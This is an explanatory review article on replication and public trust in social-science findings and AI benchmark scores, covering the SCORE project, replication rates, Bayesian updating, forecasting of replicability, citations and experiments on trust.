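# Replicability and public trust in scientific findings and AI evaluation results

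## What do replication, trust and evaluation mean here?

Replicability is the degree to which a published result recurs when researchers test the same claim again with new data. Since the early 2010s, psychologists and scholars in several other fields have argued over how many findings would replicate, usually under the heading of a "replication crisis". Artificial intelligence has a similar, more recent problem. Developers publish their models' scores on standard tests, but outsiders often cannot run the same tests themselves. In both settings, people may rely on a result more or less than it deserves.

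Many people were taught at school that a person can hold about seven items, plus or minus two, in short-term memory. Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions?*, use this example to show how differently scientists treat the same published claim. Some believe it outright, some think it roughly true with caveats, and some keep it only as a useful hypothesis to argue against. An example from AI evaluation is a score of 69.4% on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that a model must complete by calling outside software tools. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports this score as an average over repeated runs.

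To rely on the memory claim, a reader would want to know what counted as an "item", whether the researchers' calculations were correct, and whether other people would show the same limit. For the AI score, the reader would want to know which model was tested, with what instructions and tools, who or what graded the answers, and whether the model had been exposed to the tasks before. In both cases, it also matters who did the testing and what they stood to gain.

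### Three checks on a scientific finding

The vocabulary for checking results is muddled. Staff at the Center for Open Science, an American non-profit, concede in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that some of the Center's own "Reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most researchers would call replication. Economists and computational scientists sometimes swap the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replication", according to FORRT's guide for researchers, *Understanding Replications and Reproductions*. The Center has since settled on three definitions, which it adopted for SCORE, a large programme that checks published social science.

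*Reproduction* means repeating the same analysis on the same data to answer the same question. For the memory claim, someone would repeat the original calculation on the original recall records and check whether the answer is still seven. *Robustness* is whether the result holds under other reasonable analyses of the same data. If the original researchers gave credit only for items recalled in the right order, a second analyst might accept any order, or exclude participants who plainly were not trying. *Replication* means using new data to answer the same question, which here requires recruiting new participants and testing their memory.

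A replication is never an exact copy of the original study. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) gives the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could show participants Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of the stimulus the original claim needs. Calling a new study a replication therefore assumes a theory about which differences matter, and that theory can be wrong. If the result does not recur, the original may have been a fluke, the new study may have missed a real effect, or the two studies may have differed in some way that nobody thought important.

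The word "replicated" is ambiguous. In ordinary use it means that the result held up, but FORRT uses it for any attempt, whatever the outcome. It is safer to write "replication attempt" and then say whether the attempt succeeded and by what criterion. One common criterion is a statistically significant effect in the original direction. A stricter criterion may also require an effect of about the original size.

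A finding that passes one check may fail another. It can reproduce exactly because the researchers calculated correctly, yet fail in new data because their sample was unusual. The reverse also happens when a published number contains a coding error but the claim it supports holds in a new test.

One suspected cause of failed replications is *questionable research practices*, which are undisclosed choices that make false positives more likely, such as reporting only the favourable analyses. Suppose there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of showing one anyway. A researcher who tries five independent analyses has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of finding at least one "effect" to publish. Readers who see only the reported analysis will think the risk was 5%.

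*Open science practices* aim to make such choices visible. Researchers register their plans in advance and share their data, materials and code. Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses and planned analysis, with a date, before seeing the data. Mayo‐Wilson, Grant and Corker (2025) complain in *Consistent and precise description of research outputs* that people use the word for quite different documents written at different stages, so it is worth asking exactly what a "preregistered" study registered.

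### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a body whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), divides the evaluation procedure into decisions about which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses.

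In a simple case the evaluator sends the model one question at a time, wrapped in a prompt that may also contain instructions or worked examples. The model returns an answer. It usually chooses its words partly at random, and a sampling setting controls how much. A grader then marks the answer. With multiple-choice questions the grader can be a short program that finds the chosen letter and compares it with the key. Open-ended answers need a rubric and somebody to apply it, and that somebody is often another language model. The score is then the share of tasks that the model got right: 66 successes out of 95 make 69.5%. (No whole number of successes out of 95 gives 69.4%, which is a hint that the LiveMCPBench figure is an average.)

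For each run on LiveMCPBench, the grader writes a new list of key points that a good answer to the task should cover, and a language model then judges the answer against that list. The criteria for the same task can therefore differ between runs, so the score depends on chance variation in the grader as well as in the model being tested.

The *test setup* is everything around the model that affects its score, such as the prompt, the tools, the sampling settings, the time limits and the grader. Some of these choices have no single right answer. For example, an evaluator can give every model the same prompt for a clean comparison, or adjust the prompt to get the best performance from each model, which better shows what the model can do. The Network's guidance allows both, depending on the purpose, but requires the graders and scoring criteria to be the same for every model.

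The three checks carry over to AI scores fairly well. To reproduce a score, someone runs the same model on the same test with the same setup and checks whether the score matches. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, distinguishes two ways to do this. An auditor can re-score the stored answers, which should give an identical result if the scoring rule is fixed, or have the model generate new answers, which may differ even when the setup hasn't changed. Scores are harder to reproduce for models that run on a company's own servers, because the company may change the model without changing its name. The audit therefore records the date and time of each run for these models.

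An AI score is robust if the conclusion drawn from it still holds after a reasonable change of setup. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) changes one or more components of a fixed reference procedure and checks whether the evidence still supports the same conclusion, which is a looser standard than getting an identical number. If a score shifts slightly every time the test is rerun, a similarly small shift after a prompt change is not evidence that the prompt mattered. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) therefore recommends comparing every change against a baseline, which is a repeat of the test with nothing changed.

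In AI evaluation, the counterpart of replication is testing a model on different questions that measure the same ability. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes this in the design of a benchmark, with a reserve of tasks on which the scores must also hold. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "generalized accuracy" for a model's accuracy on the wider population of questions from which a benchmark's questions are a sample. A reader who wants to know whether a model is good at chemistry cares much more about that figure than about the model's accuracy on a particular set of 200 questions.

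For AI scores, the gap between reproduction and replication can be very wide because of *contamination*, which is a model's exposure to test questions or answers before the test, usually in training. A contaminated model may get the same excellent score every time someone reruns the benchmark but do worse on new questions of equal difficulty, so even honest reruns would not reveal the problem. The usual defence is a *held-out test set*, whose items the benchmark's owners keep from developers and the public so that nobody can train a model on them. NIST has started a programme of this kind, testing models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

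In *first-party evaluation* a developer tests its own model, and in *third-party evaluation* someone independent of the developer tests it. Either kind can be *closed testing*, which withholds the test items, model access, setup or full results from outsiders. Using a held-out test set makes testing closed in one respect, because outsiders cannot read questions that are kept secret to protect them.

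### Trust, and what deserves it

*Trust* is readers' willingness to rely on a result or a source. *Trustworthiness* is how much the result or source deserves to be relied on. The Center for Open Science ties trustworthiness to the quality of the methods, the control of bias and the match between claims and evidence, and warns that "trustworthy" does not mean "true". Chance can lead a careful study to a wrong answer or a careless one to the right answer.

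Given this distinction, a fall in trust can be appropriate, as when people rely less on a finding that has failed several good replication attempts. Seyd (2025), in *What is trust (in science and scientists) and is it in crisis?*, argues that the goal should be "warranted" trust, and that misplaced trust is often worse than none because it leaves people open to false claims. By that standard, a reform that raised public trust without improving research would be a failure.

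People can trust one part of science and distrust another. A person can doubt a psychological finding but respect the psychologist who proposed it, and have a low opinion of psychology but a high opinion of science in general. Seyd notes that people can trust science as an enterprise and scientists as a group to different degrees, and that their trust in scientists also depends on the field and the employer. Trust in AI evaluation results can vary in the same way. Somebody may believe a published score but distrust the company that published it, or trust the company but think the benchmark is useless.

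### Two ways of measuring it

Experiments on replication and trust lean heavily on two questionnaires. The Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, or METI, comes from Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*. They wanted to know how lay people size up an unfamiliar expert whom they meet online, so their participants read a science blog post and then rated its supposed author on pairs of opposite adjectives, on a scale with seven steps. The final version has 14 pairs:

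| Dimension | Adjective pairs |
|---|---|
| Expertise (6) | competent–incompetent, intelligent–unintelligent, well educated–poorly educated, professional–unprofessional, experienced–inexperienced, qualified–unqualified |
| Integrity (4) | sincere–insincere, honest–dishonest, just–unjust, fair–unfair |
| Benevolence (4) | moral–immoral, ethical–unethical, responsible–irresponsible, considerate–inconsiderate |

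The METI measures how trustworthy an expert seems to the people filling it in. Its name can mislead readers, because the results are evidence about trust and cannot show whether the expert deserves it.

The other questionnaire measures trust in an institution. Wingen's doctoral thesis, *Replicability, Open Science, and a Pandemic* (2022), uses five items adapted from *The Partisan Brain* (Nisbet, Cooper and Garrett, 2015), a study of political polarisation in attitudes towards the scientific community. Participants rate statements such as "I trust the psychological science community to do what is right" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Wingen calls the measure "trust in psychology" for convenience, but notes that it captures trust in the community of psychologists, not in psychological findings or methods.

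Suppose the memory study fails a replication attempt and its author says so openly. A participant filling in the METI may rate the author as more honest than before. She may hesitate to say that the psychological science community does what is right, since it published the study and taught it for years. She will probably say that the finding is not credible. Three research teams that each asked one of these questions could report that trust rose, fell slightly and fell sharply, and each would be correct about what it measured.

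Some researchers guard against this by asking several questions together. *Who is at risk of bias?* combines the 14 adjective pairs with six separate items on the credibility of the findings. *No harm in being self-corrective* adds items about the future, such as "I think, future research findings by Dr. Romberg will be credible", where Romberg is the researcher participants have just read about. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* also asks how willing people are to be vulnerable to scientific guidance, which is closer to reliance than any rating of character.

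Other instruments also measure attitudes to correction. The 21-item scale in *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* includes an item on whether it "diminishes my trust in their work" when scientists change their minds about an idea. This item needs care in studies of reactions to failed replications, because it already partly measures that reaction. General population surveys often use a single question, such as "How much do you trust scientists?" Seyd objects that one item cannot separate competence from honesty, or a lack of trust from active distrust.

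To find out whether news of a failed replication *changes* trust, researchers use a *randomised experiment*: they assign participants to different information by chance, so that the groups differ on average only in what they have read. They then compare the groups' average answers. Raw differences are hard to compare across studies, because one team may use a seven-point scale and another a six-point scale, and because people's answers spread more widely on some questions than on others. *Cohen's d* deals with this by dividing the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation within the groups, which is a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their group's average:

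d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation within groups

If readers who hear of successful replications average 5.0 on the institutional scale, readers who hear of failures average 4.4, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.2, then d = (5.0 − 4.4) / 1.2 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69% of the first group score above the average of the second, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The two groups still overlap a great deal, so many people who heard of failures trust psychology more than many who heard of successes. If the answers were clustered more tightly, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the same 0.6-point gap would give a d of 1.0.

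## How often do published findings replicate, and can readers tell which will?

Whether readers trust research too much or too little depends on how often its findings hold up. The first large estimate came from psychology. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from leading journals and published the results in 2015 as the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. Of the 97 original studies that had reported a statistically significant effect, only 36% replicated by the common criterion of a significant effect in the original direction.

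*From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* (Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues, 2026) argues that that figure is probably too low. Original studies tend to exaggerate the size of real effects, and the project's replications were often too small to detect the smaller true effects. Critics also complained that some replications differed from the originals in ways that mattered. Including later projects, several of which used much larger samples, Holzmeister and colleagues put the overall replication rate at about 50%.

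### The SCORE results

SCORE, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded, covered far more than psychology. Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, randomly selected papers published between 2009 and 2018 in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. The team took one or more positive, quantitative claims from each paper and looked for researchers able to test them again. Those researchers submitted their plans for review in advance and used the original materials where they could. Some recruited new participants, while others found existing data that the original authors had not used, such as a different survey. They completed replication attempts on 274 claims from 164 papers.

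Of the 274 claims, 151 replicated, or 55.1%. Some papers contributed several claims. If each paper counts once and its claims share the weight, the rate falls to 49.3% (80.8 of 164 papers), with a margin of error of about five points either way. Most of the failures were null results, but in nearly 10% of papers the new data showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

The replication rate ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the fields, because education's rests on only 13 papers and differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The rate was also similar whether the researchers collected new data (47.8% of papers) or used existing data (51.4%).

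The effects were also smaller in the replications. The team converted results, where possible, to Pearson's r, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The median was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring r gives the share of variation in one variable that goes along with variation in the other, so these medians correspond to about 6% and 1%. About 80% of papers had a smaller effect in the replication. A reader who correctly believes that a published effect exists will therefore often be wrong about how much it matters.

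"About half" is the answer for one definition of success. The team tried thirteen, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Five of them show why the range is so wide:

| What counts as success | Papers that pass |
|---|---|
| The original and new results, combined, show a significant effect | 74.8% |
| The new estimate falls in the range predicted from the original, allowing for chance in both studies | 51.2% |
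| The new effect is significant and in the original direction | 49.3% |
| The new estimate falls inside the original's confidence interval | 38.6% |
| The original estimate falls inside the new study's confidence interval | 28.6% |

The most generous definition of replication counts the original result as part of the evidence, although the team had chosen that result because it was positive. The strictest definition is hard for large replications to meet because their confidence intervals, the ranges of effect sizes that fit a study's data reasonably well, are narrow. A real effect therefore counts as a failure if it turns out much smaller than originally reported, or if it turns out larger. When researchers in the project gave their own verdict on whether a finding had replicated, they almost always followed statistical significance.

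Two features of the sample affect how far the result generalises. The team started work on only 198 of 1,500 eligible papers, selected largely on cost and feasibility, and nobody knows whether expensive studies replicate better or worse than cheap ones. The team also tested only positive claims. Chance has, on average, helped results that reach statistical significance, so some would look weaker on a second try even if every researcher had behaved perfectly.

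SCORE also ran the other two checks, on overlapping sets of papers. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers that researchers then tried to reproduce, 74% reproduced approximately and 54% precisely. To test robustness, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers, and 74% of the reanalyses led to the original conclusion.

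The easier checks barely predict replication. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, by Abatayo and colleagues, reports correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between pairs of the three checks. Education had the highest replication rate of any field but the lowest reproduction rate.

### Is half a low rate?

In *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, Rubin (2026) responds to the many people who took these results as bad news by arguing that nobody can call a rate "low" without saying what it should have been. Scientists could replicate nearly 100% of their findings by testing only what they already know, but they would learn almost nothing. Researchers exploring a new topic should have more failures than researchers whose results are about to shape a school policy. The right rate also depends on what one thinks science is for. Someone who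 follows Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by refuting theories, can welcome a failed replication as progress if it was well run, while someone who wants to establish that an effect exists before explaining it will want a higher rate.

The SCORE team concedes in its paper that the optimal replication rate is unknown. Noah Haber, a co-author, wrote afterwards that he was still "truly not sure" how much the rates should bother anyone. The team replies that the problem is overconfidence, which one can show by comparing what people expected with what happened, without knowing the optimal rate.

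In six studies that Rubin compares, people forecast that about 63% of findings would replicate, and about 50% did. Rubin doubts that this 13-point gap amounts to a crisis and suggests that part of the solution is to teach people to expect about 50%.

Rubin is right that a 50% replication rate does not by itself mean a field is unsound. But the 13-point gap may understate readers' overconfidence. Many of the forecasters were researchers who had signed up to think about replication, so their forecasts may not reflect ordinary readers' guesses about psychology. The gap also covers only whether effects recur, and anyone who took the published effect sizes at face value was wrong by much more. A reader who expects half of findings to replicate still doesn't know which ones will.

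### How far one replication should move a reader

A replication attempt is evidence about one claim, and readers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should change their belief in that claim. The calculation uses three numbers. The *prior* is the probability that the reader gave the claim beforehand. *Power* is the chance that the new study finds a significant effect if the effect is real. The third is the chance of a false success, where the study finds an effect that doesn't exist. Under the usual 5% threshold this is 0.025, because half of the false positives point in the wrong direction and would not count as successes.

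Suppose a reader starts at 0.5, and the replication has power of 0.9. Imagine 1,000 such claims, of which 500 are true. Of the true ones, 450 replicate and 50 fail. Of the 500 false ones, 12.5 replicate by luck and 487.5 fail. So:

belief after a success = 450 / (450 + 12.5) ≈ 0.97

belief after a failure = 50 / (50 + 487.5) ≈ 0.09

One good replication attempt should thus take a reader from complete uncertainty to near-certainty that a claim is true or that it is false. If the power is only 0.6, the true claims split into 300 successes and 200 failures, and the false ones behave as before. A success still raises belief to 0.96, but a failure lowers it only to 200 / 687.5, or about 0.29. Low power mainly reduces what a reader can learn from failures, because a weak study often fails even when the effect is real.

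The starting point matters too:

| Prior | Power | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.997 | 0.48 |

A reader with good reasons to give a claim a probability of 0.9 should drop to about even odds after one strong replication fails, and can reasonably want a second attempt. A reader who starts at 0.5 and sees one success and one failure, both with power of 0.9, should end up at 0.79. The success counts for more because a false success is rarer than a false failure.

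These numbers are close to an estimate from real data. According to Holzmeister and colleagues, Dreber and colleagues calculated in 2015 that a successful replication in the Reproducibility Project raised the median probability that a hypothesis was true from 56% to 98%, while a failed one lowered it to 6%.

A replication's power is hard to know because researchers usually calculate it from the original effect size, which tends to be too large. Suppose the true difference between two groups is d = 0.3 and the original researchers tested 50 people in each. With samples that size, a difference has to reach about 0.4 to be significant. If only significant results get published, every published estimate of this effect in the right direction will be at least a third too big, even if all the researchers were honest.

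Someone who plans a replication around that estimate will recruit too few people. By the standard bell-curve approximation, a study with 90% power to detect the original effect has about 58% power if the true effect is two-thirds as large, and about 37% if it is half as large. With 37% power, a failed replication should lower a reader's belief that the effect is real only from 50% to 39%. Holzmeister and colleagues therefore recommend 90% power to detect half to two-thirds of the original effect. If the original result only just reached significance, this requires roughly six to ten times as many participants.

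SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect of the published size. A replication with that power would have about a 64% chance of detecting an effect half as large. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) reports that in three earlier projects, the findings that replicated had on average 75% of their original size. For effects of that size, the median power of SCORE's replications was 94.5% where researchers collected new data and 83.7% where they used existing data. A typical SCORE failure is therefore strong evidence against an effect near the published size, but weaker evidence against a much smaller one.

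The calculation also makes the simplifying assumption that every effect is either real or exactly zero. In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) propose asking instead which direction an effect goes in and how likely it is to recur. A successful replication also does not show that the original researchers explained their result correctly. If both studies use the same faulty measure, both will show the same misleading pattern.

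### Can people predict which findings will replicate?

Replications are slow and costly, so most readers will have to judge most findings without one. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to judge 27 well-known findings that other researchers had already tried to replicate. Participants read a short, plain description of each finding, then said whether they thought it would replicate and how sure they were. Those who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for those who were also told how strong the original evidence was.

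The 59% is only seven percentage points above the 52% that a person would have scored by answering "yes" every time, since 14 of the 27 findings replicated. The researchers' synopsis of their 2019 preprint shows that the group did much better on findings where its members agreed. Participants largely agreed that ten findings would replicate, and nine did. They also largely agreed that four would not, including one about the consequences of having too little, and all four failed. They split on the other 13, of which five replicated. The finding that they largely agreed would replicate but didn't was that people report lower well-being after comparing themselves with someone whom everyone respects and likes.

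These people had little to judge by except plausibility, which is a useful guide. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* quotes Hoogeveen and colleagues' conclusion that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate. Expertise may add little. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), beginners and more experienced judges both did somewhat better than chance, with no significant difference between them.

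Researchers have also tried to improve forecasts by pooling judgements. In a *prediction market*, participants buy and sell contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, and the final price serves as the group's estimate of the probability. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used these prices to choose which studies to repeat. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on 41 online experiments from one prestigious journal, then repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two picked at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12.

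The difference is large, but with 12 studies on each side its true size is uncertain. The design also makes the traders look slightly more accurate than they are, because it mostly leaves out the middling studies, which are the hardest to forecast. A third of the findings that traders considered least likely to replicate did replicate.

SCORE collected human forecasts on a much larger scale. One team ran surveys and prediction markets. The other, repliCATS, had small groups estimate a claim's chances of replicating, discuss it and estimate again, and then combined the answers mathematically. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues (2026) report forecasts for 3,000 papers, which they could check against only 37 replications. The markets classified 73% correctly and the discussion groups 68%, a difference of about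 two claims. Given one claim that replicated and one that did not, both methods would rate the one that replicated higher about 76% of the time.

The Center for Open Science's announcement gives higher success rates, 76% for one method and 78% for the other, but these are the best results from a range of scoring methods. For the discussion groups, the results ranged from 59% to 78%, and *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the groups' data, lists 38 ways of combining the individual judgements. With so many scoring methods and only 37 outcomes, some method was likely to look good by luck, so the medians are safer to rely on.

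Machines did worse at first. SCORE also paid for three automated systems built to imitate expert judgements of replicability. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems matched the overall spread of human judgements modestly well but could not tell replicable claims from non-replicable ones.

Newer systems have improved on this. *Predicting replicability challenge round 3 results* reports on a public contest that the Center for Open Science opened in 2025. Entries were judged by Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a system that always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25. None of the ten teams beat that in the first round. All fifteen did in the second, when about 78% of the claims their systems rated most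 likely to replicate did so, compared with 33% of those rated least likely. In the last round, which used 41 claims from research on health behaviour, only eight of fifteen teams beat 0.25, though replication rates still differed widely between the top-rated and bottom-rated claims (61% and 29%).

The systems probably did poorly in that round for several reasons. They had learned from claims that replicated more often, and were too optimistic about the new ones. The new claims also came from a different project, and there were only 41 of them. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use each team's best entry. Even so, automated forecasts can now distinguish strong claims from weak ones nearly as well as the social scientists trading in the decision market did, though nobody has yet shown that they do so reliably in a new field.

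### Do researchers stop relying on findings that fail?

Citations give a rough idea of whether researchers consider replicability when they aren't being paid to, as they are in forecasting studies. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy took 80 papers from three replication projects in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*, and counted their citations up to the end of 2019. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the failures became public. They also read a large sample of the later citations to failed papers and found that only 12% acknowledged the failure.

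Experts seem able to spot papers that won't replicate, and the papers they rated less likely to replicate in prediction markets also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors apply lower standards when a paper's results are interesting, but acknowledge that their data cannot show this.

According to the press release, such papers "are cited 153 times more". Gelman (2024) pointed out that 153 is the difference in the number of citations, not a ratio. He also agreed with a deeper objection from his correspondent Carol Ting, that the analysis sorts papers into "replicable" and "nonreplicable" according to whether one new study reached a significance threshold. As the calculation above shows, an effect still has a fair chance of being real after one weak study fails to find it, and the psychology replications in this sample came from the underpowered 2015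 project.

Other researchers did not find the citation gap. Arslan (2019), in *Revised*, looked only at the papers in the 2015 project and found no association between replication and citations, either overall or, in an admittedly rough analysis, for the years after the results came out. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, used a machine-learning model to estimate replicability across the field and found it unrelated to citations, although papers with more media attention were more likely to fail. These results make it doubtful that weak papers generally attract more citations. But none of these studies found that a high citation count is a sign of reliability, though many readers treat it as one.

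The evidence on whether failed replications reduce a paper's influence is also mixed, though less so than it first appears. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, estimated that citations to 228 papers that had failed to replicate declined by an average of 14% over 14 years, with the drop growing over time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data ended about a year after the latest of their three projects, so they could easily have missed a slow decline. von Hippel (2022) likewise found that failures did not much reduce the influence of the original findings.

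Even a 14% decline in citations is small next to a fall in belief from 0.5 to 0.09. Citations are a poor measure of belief, since researchers also cite papers for their methods or to criticise them. How they cite a paper is better evidence of what they believe. Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) examined studies that later replications had strongly contradicted. Some authors cited the original favourably even though they also cited the replication, and only about half of them explicitly defended the original. The others may have had good reasons for discounting the replication, but they did not share them with readers.

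Part of the explanation may be that researchers seldom check for replications. Fraser, Barnett and colleagues (2020), in *The role of replication studies in ecology*, surveyed ecologists at two conferences in 2017. Asked whether an effect needs to be successfully replicated "before you believe or trust it", 43% said yes, 11% no and 46% maybe. But only 9% said they almost always check for a replication when a result seems plausible, and only 27% when it seems implausible.

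Ecologists would find few replications if they checked for them. Their median guess was that 10% of studies in their field had been replicated. An earlier literature search, which counted only self-described replications that closely followed the original methods, put the share at 0.023%, or about one in 4,300. The ecologists who answered "yes" must believe many findings that do not meet their own standard, unless they define replication more loosely. Fraser and colleagues also asked what else makes a finding believable. Of the comments from 395 people, 242 concerned study design, by far the most common topic. Another 68 mentioned open science practices, and 66 mentioned the reputation of the researcher, institution or journal.

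## What happens to trust when people learn that findings failed to replicate?

Few readers look for replications, so psychologists have run experiments in which participants read that findings had failed to replicate, then said how much they trusted the research, the researcher or the field. Trust fell in nearly all of these experiments, but the amount varied greatly depending on what participants read, what the comparison group read, and which kind of trust the researchers measured.

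### News about a whole field

In *The Replicability Crisis and Public Trust in Psychological Science*, Anvari and Lakens (2018) randomly divided 1,129 people, most of them European, into four groups. The control group read about psychological research in general. A second group read that many psychological findings had failed to replicate. A third read about the failures and questionable research practices, and a fourth read about both and the reforms meant to fix them. Everyone then rated their trust in psychology's past research, their trust in its future research, and how much the field deserved public funding.

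People who read about the failures trusted past research less than the control group did (d = 0.29). With a difference of that size, about 61% of the control group would score above the failure group's average. Adding criticism of researchers' practices seems to have made little difference. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (Ashburn-Nardo, Moss-Racusin and colleagues, 2022) summarises the result as no different from that of the failures alone. A larger drop might have been expected, because a failed replication can be bad luck, whereas a questionable practice is a choice. Perhaps participants had already assumed that researchers used such practices, or perhaps a question about past research doesn't measure opinions of the researchers.

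Among people who read only about the failures, trust in future research and support for funding did not fall significantly. (Those who also read about the reforms trusted future research less, as Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues point out.) The lack of a significant fall is by itself weak evidence that news of failures left these attitudes unharmed, since a study can easily miss a modest difference. Anvari and Lakens therefore also used *equivalence tests*, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, for example d = 0.3 in either direction. One test then checks whether the data rule out a fall that large, and another whether they rule out a rise that large. If the data rule out both, the researcher can treat the two groups as practically equivalent.

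An equivalence test can only rule out changes larger than a limit the researcher chooses. Suppose each group has about 280 people, roughly a quarter of this sample, and trust in future research is lower by d = 0.10 among those who read about failures. The margin of error for an equivalence test is then about 0.14, so the fall could plausibly be between −0.04 (a tiny rise) and 0.24. That range includes zero, so the fall is not significant. It also lies entirely within 0.3 of zero, the chosen limit, so the groups count as equivalent. If the researcher had set the limit at 0.2, the same data would have been inconclusive.

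Wingen, Berkessel and Englich first asked what people expect. They recruited 271 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for short paid tasks, and paid them 50 cents each. Participants read a plain description of the Reproducibility Project: Psychology and guessed how many of its 100 findings had replicated. The average guess was 60.9, but guesses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22.9. Only eleven participants had heard of the project, and the one who claimed to know the result said 14.

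People who guessed a higher replication rate also had more trust in the psychological science community (r = 0.33). The guesses account for about 11% of the variation in trust. Causation could run in either direction, because people who already trust psychologists would expect more of their findings to replicate.

A second study tested whether reported replication rates affect trust. Researchers randomly assigned 269 new participants to read that 39, 61 or 83 of the 100 findings had replicated. The middle figure was the average guess from the first study, and the other two were about one standard deviation below and above it. Average trust on the seven-point scale was 4.63 among those who read 39, 4.94 among those who read 61 and 5.26 among those who read 83. The difference between the lowest and highest groups was d = 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.79).

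A third study repeated the comparison between 39 and 83 with different participants and found almost the same difference (d = 0.48). The effect therefore replicated, though the same team ran the study on the same website with the same description.

Comparisons with the middle group are more informative about the effect of bad news. Trust was lower among people who read that the replication rate was 39% than among those who read 61%, but the difference was only d = 0.22 and not significant. The difference between the 61% and 83% groups was about the same size (d = 0.24) and also not significant. These results are what we would expect if trust rises steadily with the replication rate and the groups, with about 90 people each, were too small to detect half of the full effect. Wingen calculated that the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of d = 0.37 or more.

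All of these participants read a few short paragraphs. Chopik and colleagues (2018), in *How (and Whether) to Teach Undergraduates About the Replication Crisis in Psychological Science*, instead tested a one-hour lecture on why replications fail and the recommended remedies. According to Foster (2025), in *Replication Crisis*, 194 undergraduates answered the same survey a week before and a week after the lecture. Afterwards they trusted psychological studies slightly less but saw psychology as more similar to the natural sciences. Changes across the attitude questions ranged from d = −0.36 to d = 0.21, according to *Teaching open and reproducible scholarship*, a review of research on such courses.

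The changes are small, and there was no control group that missed the lecture, so other things the students learned in their psychology course during those two weeks could have changed their answers. In Foster's own study, 168 students at the University of Manitoba answered some of the same questions before and after a ten-minute video about the crisis. After the video, answers to "I trust the results of studies done by psychologists" no longer correlated with answers to the other attitude questions, such as whether students liked psychology. A single score combining these answers could therefore stay level while trust in the results changed.

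### News about one study and its author

Most news about failed replications is about a particular study, and readers may judge the researcher as well as the result. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2020), in *Replication Crisis = Trust Crisis?*, tested this with 484 people, mainly from Germany. Participants learned about one study and a later attempt to replicate it, by either the original lab or another lab. The attempt either succeeded or failed.

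Participants rated both the study and the researcher higher after a successful replication and lower after a failed one. Hendriks and colleagues report a *partial eta squared* of 0.15 for both the strength of the evidence and the researcher's expertise. The outcome therefore accounted for 15% of the variation in ratings that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, 0.15 corresponds to a d of about 0.84. This conversion is rough for a more complicated design like this one, but the effect is clearly much larger than those for a whole field.

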